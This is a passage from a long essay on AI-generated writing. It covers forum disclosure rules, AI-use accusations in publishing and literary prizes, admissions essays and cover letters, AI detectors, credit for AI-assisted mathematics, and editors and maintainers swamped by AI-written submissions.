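A second objection is that most informative writing is about the world, so readers should care how accurate it is, not whose mind it came from. Benson-Tilsen answers that people can't check most of what they hear, including expert opinions and personal stories, and have to rely on the speaker. That is a good reason to want a person to have checked the claims, but not a reason to want that person to have written the sentences, as the boiler report shows.

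Others say that someone can know exactly what she thinks and need a model only to say it well. Benson-Tilsen thinks having a thought and wording it are hard to separate, because writing leads to new thoughts that people who skip it never have. This is plausible for an essay that works out a view, but less so for the nurse, who did her thinking on the ward.

The remaining objection is to the second step, that no mind stands behind a model's text. The essay claims that a model will not correct itself or run experiments. A commenter pointed out that GPT-5 did both when given a research task. Benson-Tilsen replied that models lack the deeper processes that create the new concepts novel science needs. That reply has become harder to defend since a model found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

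But the practical advice can hold without the second step. Another commenter noted that a model's text is not *your* testimony, whether or not it is testimony at all. If Claude has something like views, publishing them under your own name is like publishing a colleague's views as yours. One LessWrong member would therefore give models their own accounts, so they could gain or lose standing for what they post.

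### Two forums write rules

In March 2026 LessWrong based a rule on the essay. The forum had previously told members to spend at least a minute on every 50 words they wrote with AI, include only what they had verified, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The moderators admit that the last condition amounted to a ban, which they enforced fairly consistently on newcomers and very inconsistently on everyone else.

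Under the new rule, AI text has to go in a block labelled with the model's name. This covers anything a model wrote, even if a person edited it, and anything a person wrote that a model "substantially" revised. The moderators define "substantially" with "We'll know it when we see it." Members need not label light edits, or facts and arguments they found with a model's help and put into their own words. Software scans posts and rejects those that seem to contain too much unlabelled AI text.

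The moderators credit Benson-Tilsen, but their argument requires only that the person posting a text didn't write it, not that models lack minds. When a reader asks why the author is so confident of a claim, the author may reply, "Oh, uh, I didn't write that sentence", and admit to not being confident at all. The moderators add that models often change a text's meaning while editing it, by adding qualifiers or swapping words, and that authors tend not to notice. One moderator said that people who post a text imply that each sentence is worth a reader's time, and worried that those who post a model's text may not have asked themselves whether it is.

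Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, objected that the rule treated very different kinds of AI help alike. Nanda often dictates a draft, has Gemini turn it into prose modelled on earlier posts, and edits the result. Under the rule, several of Nanda's most popular posts seemed to need the label, which many readers would take as a sign to skip them. The moderators replied that they had not meant the rule to cover dictation with light editing, and that their detector scored all four posts Nanda listed at zero.

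A member then proposed that authors simply declare that they stand by a post as much as if they had written it themselves. A moderator agreed that this was roughly the real standard, but had been surprised by how badly people, including some of the forum's most respected members, judged whether they met it. This is only an impression, but it counts against relying on such declarations alone.

Other members complained about the blocks themselves. One pointed out that when a person and a model trade drafts, the result rarely divides into human paragraphs and AI paragraphs. Several could barely see the blocks, which differ from the rest of a post mainly in their typeface. The announcement contained a block by Claude, and one reader nearly complained that the announcement broke its own rule before noticing the block's label. The moderators had made the blocks subtle because they feared that authors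 would avoid conspicuous ones.

The moderators want members to mean what they post, but the rule mostly concerns who chose the words. Members can comply by paraphrasing a model's claims without much believing them, yet they have to label a paragraph written by a model, or ask the moderators for an exception, even if they believe every word of it. One member said it mattered far more to know whether a model had supplied the facts, which the rule doesn't require authors to disclose.

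A LessWrong member suggested tagging each post with the amount of AI involvement. A moderator rejected this because posts often contain remarks such as "I was surprised by X", and readers cannot tell from a label saying that a post is 50% AI-written which of those remarks report something a person felt. The EA Forum adopted labels of this kind in July.

Its earlier policy had asked authors to disclose AI writing at the top of a post. Some people who had used AI only for research, or not at all, wrote disclosures they didn't need. Others posted low-effort AI text under a note claiming they had substantially edited it and endorsed it. The moderators had been using Pangram to settle doubtful cases and found it remarkably accurate. They now scan every post with it and label some "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". They set the boundaries so that some posts with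 a little AI writing get no label. Authors can see the result while drafting and can dispute it with the moderators.

The moderators rejected a ban because some writers find AI very helpful and some readers don't mind it. They also rejected having no rule, because they had seen many posts that looked substantial but contained only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas. A label lets readers decide for themselves. One member compared this to listing the ingredients on a food packet. Another replied that people need the list because they can't see what is in the food, whereas they can see all of a text.

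The comparison with food works for what readers can't see in a text, such as whether the author believes it. But an automatic label doesn't show them that either. A post that a Kenyan health worker thought through in Swahili and had a model translate could get the same label as one that a student generated in ten seconds. Readers could tell the two posts apart by the authors' own notes, if they believed them. The EA Forum still allows such notes but no longer requires them.

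### Novels and prizes

A novelist doesn't vouch for the events in a novel, so most of the testimony argument does not apply to fiction, but some readers still want a human author. The Irish Times' *After the Shy Girl controversy, where does publishing's AI problem leave authors* (2026) describes the reviewer Rachel Louise Atkin, who read the horror novel *Shy Girl* in a day and recommended it widely. After its publisher withdrew it over suspected AI use, she said she would have avoided it if she had known for certain that AI had written it. She had enjoyed the book, so her objection can't be to its quality. The publisher, Hachette, reviewed the book at length but made no definitive statement on the claims of AI use, according to the University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026).

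Publishers also have a commercial reason to care. As SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) explains, American copyright law does not protect machine-generated material without enough human authorship, so a publisher might pay millions for a novel that anyone could copy. Both publishers and readers therefore depend on testimony outside the story, the author's claim to have written it. Several people had to defend such claims in 2026.

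Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in Dallas, had a two-book deal worth over $2 million with Minotaur, part of Macmillan, for a debut crime novel called *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*. At the end of July, Falade's agents withdrew the book amid allegations of AI use. Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) quotes their email, in which they said they could no longer "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved from origin to completion". They also indicated that parts of Falade's account had changed. Falade denied using AI and pointed to time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages. OECD's *Author Loses $2M Book Deal After AI Use Allegations Spark Controversy* (2026), an AI-incident database entry with a machine-written summary, records that Falade also alleged racial bias. Nobody has made a formal finding either way.

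An agent vouches for a manuscript to publishers, much as an author vouches for it to the agent, and an agent who has lost confidence in it can't honestly go on doing so. In a similar case in November, the agent Sara O'Keefe withdrew *Wild Horse Country*, a debut by Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, after hearing concerns about AI. In a letter that Schmidt reprinted on the newsletter site Substack, O'Keefe said that the author had supplied eleven drafts and a notebook of plans, but that a significant question remained. According to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*, O'Connor Mertens says that her drafts, handwritten notes and research show that she wrote it.

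Prize juries gave drafts more weight. The accusation that AI wrote "The Serpent in the Grove", Jamir Nazir's entry for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, spread after Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, posted on 18 May that a fully AI-generated story seemed to have won the Caribbean regional prize (the post is reproduced in Global Voices' *The serpent in the code*, 2026). Pangram's *AI is writing prize winning fiction* claimed that three of the five regional winners showed strong signs of AI use. According to Newswav's *AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize*, *Granta*'s publisher, Sigrid Rausing, reported Claude's opinion that a human had almost certainly not written Nazir's story unaided, but added that "perhaps we never will know".

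All the shortlisted writers denied using AI. The prize's organisers said they did not run entries through AI checkers because the stories were unpublished and the writers had not consented (Commonwealth Foundation, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, 2026). The foundation then spent a month interviewing the regional winners and examining their drafts, time-stamped files and notes. On 22 June, its director-general announced that it was satisfied that none of them had used AI to write the winning stories (Farook, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, 2026). About a week later, Nazir won the overall prize from 7,806 entries. *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (Repeating Islands, 2026) reports that *Granta* ended its partnership with the prize.

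The Caine Prize has also finished the review it opened after *The Atlantic* reported Pangram's flag. Its winner, Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, denies using AI. An independent digital forensics investigator examined the data in four drafts, which recorded up to 27 hours of writing and editing. In a statement on its *Press* page dated 11 November, the prize said that the review found no evidence of generative AI and that the award stands. From 2027, shortlisted writers must sign an AI declaration.

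*The Atlantic* defended its article by noting that Pangram had rated all 25 previous winners as fully human. A detector with so few false alarms gives a prize good reason to investigate. But the investigators had evidence about this particular writer, which a detector lacks. File data records when sentences went into a document but not where they came from, so the interviews matter as well.

The Prix Goncourt, France's leading literary award, investigated the Haitian-Canadian author Thélyson Orélien and dropped his novel from its longlist, although he denied using AI. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) covers this prize and two others, and reports that the Caine Prize's chair, Ellah Wakatama, calls the pattern of accusations racist. Even an accurate AI detector can be used unfairly if people mainly run it on writers they already doubt.

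Publishers have no common practice for dealing with AI writing. Penguin Random House has said publicly that it uses detection software (Friedman, 2026, *Writers' AI Fears Often Run Ahead of the Facts*). Coach House Books in Toronto considers the tools unreliable and asks its writers to be open about any use of AI (McGrath, 2026, *Publishers rely on trust, not tech, to ensure books aren't AI-generated*).

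The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, ran a small test of five AI detectors and found, as larger tests have, that some are far more reliable than others. Its *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* (2026) advises publishers to disclose their methods and give authors a full chance to defend themselves. It also says publishers should never cancel a contract or withdraw a book because of accusations or detector results alone, since this would be a material breach of contract. But the Guild's *AG Updates AI Best Practices for Writers* warns authors that many book contracts include a promise that the work is original, which undisclosed AI text may break.

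## Writing as proof of ability and ground for credit

A teacher who sets an essay on the causes of the French Revolution wants to find out what the pupil can do. She already knows the causes, and it hardly matters to her whether the pupil is sincere. If a model wrote the essay, she could check every claim, find them all true and still learn nothing about the pupil.

### What a test measures

Specialists in testing call this a problem of validity, meaning how well a test measures what its users think it measures. A driving test measures a candidate's driving because she is the one driving. If her brother drove instead, a faultless drive would be good evidence of his ability. Checking a text's content more thoroughly doesn't solve the problem, because nothing is wrong with the text and the marker needs to know where it came from.

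How much a marker needs to know about how an essay was written depends on which ability the assignment tests. Suppose a Vietnamese student writes a history essay in English and has a model correct the grammar. The corrected essay doesn't show how well she writes English, but it may show her knowledge of history better than the draft did, because the argument is easier to follow. If the model also supplied two of the four causes she discusses, the essay is poor evidence of both her English and her history. A school therefore has to decide what an assignment is for before it can say which kinds of help would make it a poor test.

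Application essays are harder to sort this way because universities have used them to judge writing ability, motivation and fit with the programme all at once.

### One master's programme, 2020 to 2025

The most detailed evidence on application essays comes from *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), which analysed 7,462 applications to a competitive American master's programme in public policy. Each application included five essays of 250 to 500 words. Applicants had to sign a statement that they had received no prohibited help, and from 2023 the statement ruled out generative AI. In the 2025 cycle, 56% of applicants still submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classed, with high confidence, as mostly AI-written.

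That share probably understates how common banned AI use was, because it leaves out essays that mixed human and AI writing, which the programme also banned. False flags can't explain the share, since GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from the three cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect.

The share was 69.3% among international applicants and 38.6% among domestic ones. Isley and colleagues found no sign that the detector wrongly flagged international applicants more often, so the gap seems to reflect a real difference in AI use. AI use was mostly unrelated to standardised test scores.

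Isley and colleagues had a model grade each essay on seven qualities, from grammar to commitment to public service, and weighted the grades to match the judgement of five admissions officers. The combined score had a correlation of 0.70 with the officers' ratings. Quality rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, especially among international applicants. Most of the gain was in grammar, style and clarity, with less improvement in voice, leadership and other matters of substance.

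In the 2023 and 2024 cycles, applicants with AI-written essays were admitted less often than others, even though their essays were better. The size of the gap depends heavily on what the comparison takes into account.

| Comparison | Drop in chance of admission per AI-written essay | Drop for a typical AI user, with 2.32 such essays |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 7.7 points | 17.9 points |
| Adjusted for about 400 facts about the applicant | 1.5 points | 3.5 points |
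| Adjusted for essay quality as well | 2.6 points | 6.0 points |

The middle row combines two effects. AI improves an essay, which helps the applicant, but it also makes the essay sound like AI, which seems to hurt. The last row compares essays of similar quality. This removes the benefit and leaves a larger penalty.

Nobody assigned applicants at random to use AI, so the study can't prove that AI use caused the drop. Adjustment removed about four-fifths of the raw gap, so AI users were less likely to get in for other reasons too. Another difference that the files recorded badly, such as how much someone wanted the place, could account for some of the remaining 1.5 points. But Isley and colleagues had the same files as the admissions officers, which leaves less room for hidden differences than in most studies of this kind. The 2.6-point estimate may be distorted because it adjusts for essay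 quality, which is partly a result of using AI. The 2025 decisions can't resolve these problems, because the programme overhauled its admissions after seeing the findings and Isley and colleagues left out that year's outcomes.

An experiment with the five officers suggests how a penalty could arise. Each rated up to 100 essays, half probably written by humans and half probably by AI, and guessed which were which. Given one of each, an officer would have rated the AI essay as more AI-like about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. GPTZero flagged 67.8% of the essays the officers suspected were AI-written, so if the detector was right, about a third of their suspicions were mistaken.

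The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected a model had written. This held after adjusting for the essays' measured quality, and whether a model had actually written an essay made no detectable difference. An applicant who wrote every word but sounded like a chatbot would presumably have lost as many marks.

The programme ran no detector and had no procedure for enforcing its ban, so if the penalty is real, readers enforced the ban on their own hunches. This is a worse way to screen for authorship than an announced check with a good detector, because hunches are wrong far more often and applicants can't reply to a suspicion they never hear about.

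### Cover letters

Employers have the same problem and less time to solve it. Economists call a cover letter a signal, meaning a visible sign of a quality the employer can't see. A signal works only if good candidates can produce it more easily than weak ones can.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an employer has 100 applicants, 30 of them good. Before chatbots, perhaps 80% of the good applicants and 20% of the others wrote a letter tailored to the job. That makes 24 letters from good applicants and 14 from weaker ones, so an applicant who sent a tailored letter had a 63% chance of being good. If chatbots lead nearly everyone to send one, say 95% of the good applicants and 90% of the rest, that chance falls to 31%, and the employer would do about as well choosing at random. This happens even if every letter is true and well written.

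In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. According to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, an employer there may receive around 60 applications within minutes and has little information beyond the price and the letter. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to measure how closely each application matched the job. Before such models arrived, employers would pay considerably more for a worker who had tailored the application, but afterwards they would not.

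Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which letters reveal nothing about ability. Compared with the market before language models, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures estimate what happens if letters lose all their value, and some letters may still be informative. When letters stop revealing ability, able applicants lose a way to stand out, including those who never used a chatbot.

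Two field experiments with cover letters point the same way. In *Labor market signals* (2026), AI improved letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters care little about. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves. Employers therefore have a reason to ask who wrote a letter, even when everything in it is true.

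Knowledge at Wharton's *AI is killing the cover letter* points out that a letter can also show that someone wants a particular job rather than any job. Spending an hour on a letter used to be fair evidence of that, but a model can now write fifty letters that sound equally eager in the same time.

### Detect or redesign

An institution that still needs evidence of ability can keep assigning the same work and try to detect AI use, or it can change what it assigns.

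After five months of work, a committee of faculty, students and staff at MIT (2026) advised instructors in August against relying on AI detectors. It warned that detectors may mistake the writing of non-native speakers or neurodivergent students for AI, and that even rare mistakes make students anxious. Detectors are also unlikely to notice that a student used AI for an outline or to edit a section. Students can run their text through "humanizers", programs that remove the traces detectors look for, which leads to an arms race that helps nobody. Instructors also told the committee that policing AI use was harming their relationship with students.

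Part of this is out of date. The best detectors now flag almost no human-written English as AI, and Pangram often catches text that a model has edited. The arguments about outlines and trust hold up better. Detectors that analyze wording mostly miss borrowed ideas, and the argument about trust would apply even to a perfect detector.

The committee prefers to change the work, and each way of doing that has a price.

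**Supervised exams** establish who did the writing. The committee prefers them to "lockdown" browsers, which take over a student's computer during an online test. It found those buggy and too much like surveillance. But exams require a room and reward speed. MIT's long problem sets were meant to test whether a student could stay with a hard problem for days, which no two-hour exam can do. The committee also fears that students will neglect the problem sets if exams carry most of the marks. Exams are harder on people who write slowly, work in a second language or depend on software to write at all, so a school that relies entirely on them may replace one validity problem with another.

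Oral exams let an examiner ask students to explain their answers, but examining a class of 300 for twenty minutes each takes 100 hours. The committee accepts that this would mean more teaching assistants and perhaps limits on class size. A student with a stammer or a strong accent may also come across as less able than she is, and the examiner can't mark her anonymously.

**Records of drafts** take fewer resources. The committee suggests that students write on platforms that save each version and hand in the history with the essay. An essay that appears complete within a few minutes, when comparable work takes hours, needs explaining. But anyone patient enough can retype a model's essay slowly, with pauses, and a student who drafts on paper will have an honest record that looks suspicious. A long revision history is therefore better at supporting a student under suspicion than at proving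 that nobody else helped.

The committee also recommends take-home work paired with a conversation in class, and portfolios built over a semester. In some cases it recommends allowing students to use AI. Students in MIT's advanced software engineering class can now build something close to a commercial product in a term, so the instructor can judge how they design and test it. This is a valid test of a different skill, which many of them will use at work.

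These remedies suit a university that sees its students every week. The policy programme received about 1,240 applications a year from all over the world. Interviewing each applicant for 20 minutes would take more than 400 hours, so the programme would probably have to interview only a shortlist, still chosen partly from their essays.

### Misconduct cases in court

MIT's discipline committee does not accept a detector's output as sufficient evidence. American judges have ruled on few such cases, and two of those cases show how much evidence other than a detector's output matters.

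In *Harris v. Adams* (2024), the parents of a Massachusetts high-school student sued after his school punished him for using AI on a history project. Turnitin's detector had flagged the work, and the teacher also checked the document's revision history. The student had spent about 52 minutes in the document, while classmates had spent seven to nine hours. His work also cited books that do not exist. A federal magistrate judge refused to order the school to change his grade while the case went on, because the officials had good grounds for their conclusion.

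Adelphi University in New York disciplined a first-year student after Turnitin flagged a history essay as AI-generated, though he said he had written it himself. In January 2026 a state judge found that the decision had no valid basis and ordered the university to clear his record.

Judges in such cases usually ask whether the institution followed its own procedures and had a reasonable basis for its finding, rather than decide for themselves whether the student used AI. The revision history and the invented books gave the Massachusetts school that basis.

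### Less praise, the same blame

Doubt about who did the work affects praise, pay and professional reputation as well as grades. In *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023), Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that people who use AI can deserve blame for a bad text without deserving credit for a good one. In a 2023 post of the same title on Philosophical Disquisitions, co-author John Danaher argues that people can deserve blame for carelessness even if they meant no harm, but credit takes effort, talent or sacrifice. On his account, AI removes much of the effort but people still have a duty to be careful, so credit becomes harder to deserve while the standard for blame stays the same.

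If a charity worker has a model write a grant application, and the charity has to return the money because of a false figure in it, she can't excuse herself by blaming the software. She deserves little credit for the application's elegant prose. But if she spent months finding out what the town's homeless people needed, the funder can fairly credit her with that. The argument against giving credit concerns text produced without much skill or effort, and plenty of AI-assisted text took both.

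Public opinion partly fits the theory. Earp, Porsdam Mann, Liu and colleagues asked people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore how much credit or blame the user of a language model deserved. Participants generally gave more credit for a good result when the model was personalised to the user than when it was standard. For harmful results, personalisation made no significant difference to blame, with a partial exception in China. British participants blamed people more for using any model than for using none. This goes beyond the theory, which holds that the standard for blame should stay the same.

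In *Authorship without writing*, Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) compare people who use AI to write with senior authors in the sciences. In many fields, the senior author directs the work and approves a draft that junior colleagues wrote. If that is authorship, they argue, some people who direct a model and approve its draft are authors too, and a field that rejects this conclusion has to rewrite its criteria. The analogy also raises the question of how much credit some senior authors deserved in the first place.

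### What copyright protects

In American copyright law, authorship depends on expression rather than effort. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture, listing his AI system as its sole author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a copyrighted work must have a human author, and a year later the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

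That left open how much a person must contribute when working with a model. The US Copyright Office addressed this in a January 2025 report, which concluded that prompts alone do not currently give users enough control over the result to make them its authors. People can own the parts they wrote themselves, their changes to a model's output, and the way they selected and arranged the material. The shopkeeper who typed a single line and pasted the result onto his website probably owns nothing in it, and a competitor could copy the post. The consultant owns the two paragraphs she rewrote and any of her own phrasing that survived from the recording.

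Copyright protects the wording of a text but not the ideas or theorems in it, so it can't settle who deserves credit for a discovery. A mathematician who has a new idea and lets a model write the paper might own little of the text but deserve all the credit.

### Who signs a proof

In mathematics, the question of credit has become urgent because models now produce many of the ideas. The share of math preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August (Abrishami, 2026, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). By August, 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. By late November, about half of new papers disclosed some AI contribution, according to Quanta Magazine's dispatch *Transformation*.

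OpenAI puts its own name on its papers, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, reserves authorship for humans. Several mathematicians refused to sign it because they would sometimes credit an AI system as the author of a valid proof it had generated. In his reply to them, Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, the mathematician Michael Harris concedes that the declaration's position does not follow from any abstract definition of an author and calls the position a political statement. That seems right, and it makes the declaration easier to defend, since a profession can decide whom its rewards are for.

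A dispute in September showed that a correct proof settles little about credit. OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents working together had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. The agents proved that a breakdown can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and OpenAI released a version of the proof in Lean.

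Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working privately on closely related problems for about a year, using several companies' models. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports conflicting accounts. Buckmaster says the pair had their own machine-checked proof by 22 August and contacted OpenAI on 3 September, after hearing that it had learned of their progress. OpenAI says its agents started on 1 September, after rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company denies any ties to other research. Buckmaster also alleges that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI twice proposed leaving Alpöge off a possible joint paper because he worked for a rival. Bubeck gives a different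 account of their conversations.

Lean can't show who had the idea, who reached the proof first or who had heard what from whom. Answering those questions requires the history of the proof, and here the two sides give different accounts of it.

András Juhász of the University of Oxford thinks mathematicians should worry less about this. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), Juhász admits to fearing for mathematicians' jobs, but argues that the aim is to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether people or machines make the discoveries. That is a good answer for someone who wants to use a theorem, but a department choosing between two candidates still has to know what each can do.

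In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes that evaluators disregard everything in a paper that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if the author did it by hand, and give credit for what is left, such as choosing the problem, finding a decisive reformulation or creating a concept. This is a better measure of what a human added to mathematics than of that person's ability, because a difficult argument that someone worked out alone is still evidence of talent months later, when a new model can produce it in an hour.

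In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose that departments stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability and rely more on talks, discussion, oral examination and joint work. This is close to what the MIT committee recommends for undergraduates, and it also takes more time. A hiring committee can skim a list of publications in five minutes, but it needs most of a day to find out whether a candidate understands them.

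## When reading costs more than writing

An editor who receives a thousand manuscripts can't spend a day on each, the way a department choosing between two candidates can. Until recently editors had little need to, because each manuscript had taken somebody weeks or months to write. Few people would do that much work on a paper they expected to fail, so the effort of writing kept down both the number of papers and the number of hopeless ones.

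Open-source software projects depended on the same thing. They publish their code and let strangers propose changes, called pull requests, which a maintainer (often a volunteer) reads before accepting. In *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, Wiles (2026) remembers when contributors had to carve pull requests "out of granite with a chisel".

A one-sentence prompt can now produce more code than a reviewer can get through. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026), who helps maintain the data software Apache DataFusion, describes contributors who sent more than ten pull requests in a day. Lamb's comments on code often got what looked like a model's unedited reply within minutes. The contributor had put in almost no effort, and Lamb was left to do the checking. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation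 survey in which maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern.

Conferences are also receiving many more submissions. *Explaining the New Policies*, a document from STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, reports that submissions to SODA and ITCS, two others in the field, rose by 50% and 66% in a year. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, rose from 12,000 to 20,000 and then to 60,000. Machine learning was already growing fast before AI could write papers, so AI explains only part of this increase.

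Reviewers who can't keep up may also have a model do the reading. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* reports that Pangram analysed 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 and labelled 21% of them fully AI-generated. Each reviewer had been given two weeks to read five papers.

### When a pile is worth reading

Reading a group of submissions is worthwhile only if

share worth accepting × value of one > cost of reading one

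Suppose each paper sent to a workshop takes six hours of reviewers' time, and the organisers would gladly spend 40 hours to find a good one. Reading a group of papers is worthwhile if more than 6/40, or 15%, of them are good. The workshop receives 300 papers. People wrote 100, of which 25 are good, and AI models wrote 200, of which 10 are good. Overall, 11.7% are good, so reading everything wastes time. Reading only the human-written papers is worthwhile, since 25% of them are good, compared with 5% of the AI-written ones.

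There are other ways to reduce the reading burden besides rejecting the AI-written papers unread. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad*, Munger (2026) guesses that putting a paper through review takes an editor about 20 times as long as desk-rejecting it. Munger asks editors to desk-reject papers for bad prose, without mentioning AI. Suppose a quick look at a workshop paper takes a twentieth of six hours, or 18 minutes, and lets an editor reject 60% of the weak papers and none of the good ones.

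| Policy | Good papers found | Hours spent | Value of the good papers minus the hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 35 | 1,800 | −400 |
| Reject AI-written papers unread | 25 | 600 | +400 |
| Quick look at everything, then review the rest | 35 | 936 | +464 |

Here the quick look works better than even a free, perfectly accurate detector. The detector would work better if the editor could spot fewer than about 56% of the weak papers. Editors may also be guessing at origin when they think they are judging quality. Munger claims to recognise AI prose on sight, but the admissions officers at the policy programme probably thought they could too, and about a third of their suspicions seem to have been wrong.

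The share of good work in a group can also change within months, as it did at curl, a widely used tool for moving data over networks. From April 2019 curl paid people who found security flaws in it. In the scheme's early years more than 15% of reports turned out to be real vulnerabilities, but from 2025 fewer than 5% did (Chiang, 2026, *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*). Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, blamed a flood of poor AI-generated reports. In January 2026 seven reports arrived within sixteen hours, and none identified a vulnerability.

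Suppose, using invented numbers, that checking a report takes three hours and learning of a real vulnerability is worth 30 hours. Reading reports is then worthwhile if more than 10% describe real vulnerabilities. In 2025 fewer than 5% did, so checking 100 reports would have taken 300 hours and found vulnerabilities worth less than 150. Stenberg tried using a form that asked people to declare AI use, but LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reports that it worked for three or four reports before submitters stopped admitting to it. People he banned could come back the next day with a new account. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports. According to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026), the aim was to remove the incentive for badly researched reports, "AI generated or not".

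By spring, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), there were twice as many reports as before, nearly all showed signs of AI help, and 15 to 16% were confirmed as real. Using the same invented figures, 100 of these reports would take 300 hours and turn up vulnerabilities worth at least 450. A rule against AI-written reports, which would have looked sensible in 2025, would have excluded almost every real vulnerability in 2026. It would have done some damage earlier too, since *curl Removes Bug Bounties* mentions more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had already led to fixes. Models got better in the same months that curl stopped paying bounties, so it is hard to say which did more to improve the reports.

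Good reports also take time to read. Even if a pile is worth reading by the formula, nobody may have the hours to read it, and then an institution has to limit submissions.

### The NeurIPS position papers

The AI conference NeurIPS has a track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. In 2026 the track let authors use AI in the research but required them to write the paper substantially themselves, with AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". Authors had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule.

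In June NeurIPS (2026) published the chairs' account of how they enforced the rule. They rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) and said they would reject another 123 (12.7%) unless their authors proved that they had complied.

The chairs' main reason was the burden on reviewers. They accept that an author could use AI responsibly, by checking every line and using the model only to rephrase their own ideas. But a reviewer can't distinguish that paper from one nobody checked. Submitting AI-generated text therefore "externalises the cost of verifying that work" to reviewers, who spend the time the author saved.

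To find the papers, the chairs used Pangram, which splits a text into windows and flags each one it rates more than 75% likely to contain AI text. A paper's score is the share of its windows that Pangram flags. With the default windows of 250 to 350 words, 28.2% of the 969 submissions scored 100%, compared with 8.2% of the track's 2025 papers and 2.1% of a sample of 2026 submissions to the conference's track on evaluations and datasets. As a control, the chairs ran Pangram on 159 papers from the 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, which took place before ChatGPT's release. All scored below 50%.

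A small amount of AI text can get a large window flagged, so the chairs tried smaller ones. They had ChatGPT generate ten position papers, which scored 100% on average with the default windows, 91% with windows of about 100 words and 61.8% with windows of about 50. They settled on 100 words, which cut the share of submissions scoring 90% or more from 42.7% to 12.7%.

They also took a 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5 change it in ways ranging from proofreading to writing a new passage. Pangram flagged the clearly impermissible edits and none of the permissible ones. When the model finished a passage that a person had begun, Pangram never flagged the result if the model had written a fifth or less of it.

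The chairs then set these thresholds:

| Score | Further evidence | Submissions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 | Rejected without appeal |
| 80% or more | An author had sent several solo papers, at least one scoring this high, or had another paper rejected | 79 | Rejected without appeal |
| 50% or more | The author declared no AI use, or declared nothing | 22 | Rejected without appeal |
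| 80 to 90% | None | 123 | Rejected unless the authors showed they had complied |

Authors in the last group had until 15 June, less than two weeks after the post appeared. They had to share the paper's version history and point out the version from before they used AI, the one from just after the AI's heaviest edits, and the one they submitted. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked the result.

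This puts the burden of proof on the author. The chairs think it "inappropriate for the research community as a whole to bear the cost" of telling careful users of AI from careless ones, and say that anyone who uses AI extensively should keep records. This is a reasonable rule for the future, because an author can easily keep drafts and a reviewer can't reconstruct them. But the policy they reprint in their post asked authors to declare AI use and did not mention keeping drafts. The chairs offered to consider other evidence, which may have helped some authors who had no drafts.

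### Doubts about the evidence

The tests were small. Even if Pangram wrongly flags none of ten passages, its true error rate on such passages could be as high as 26%. A paper lost its place only if Pangram flagged at least half of its windows, and usually 80% or more, so a few mistakes would not matter. But mistakes within a paper aren't independent. If an author has a model smooth every paragraph in the same way, Pangram might flag them all.

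Nobody knows how the real submissions were written, so the errors among the 178 can't be counted. The risk of error was probably tiny for authors who used no AI, given the FAccT control and the results of larger tests of Pangram. The doubtful cases are submissions whose authors wrote a full draft and then had a model polish it. The rule allowed copy-editing but didn't define its limits, and Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 64.4% of human-written abstracts after Gemini had improved the prose.

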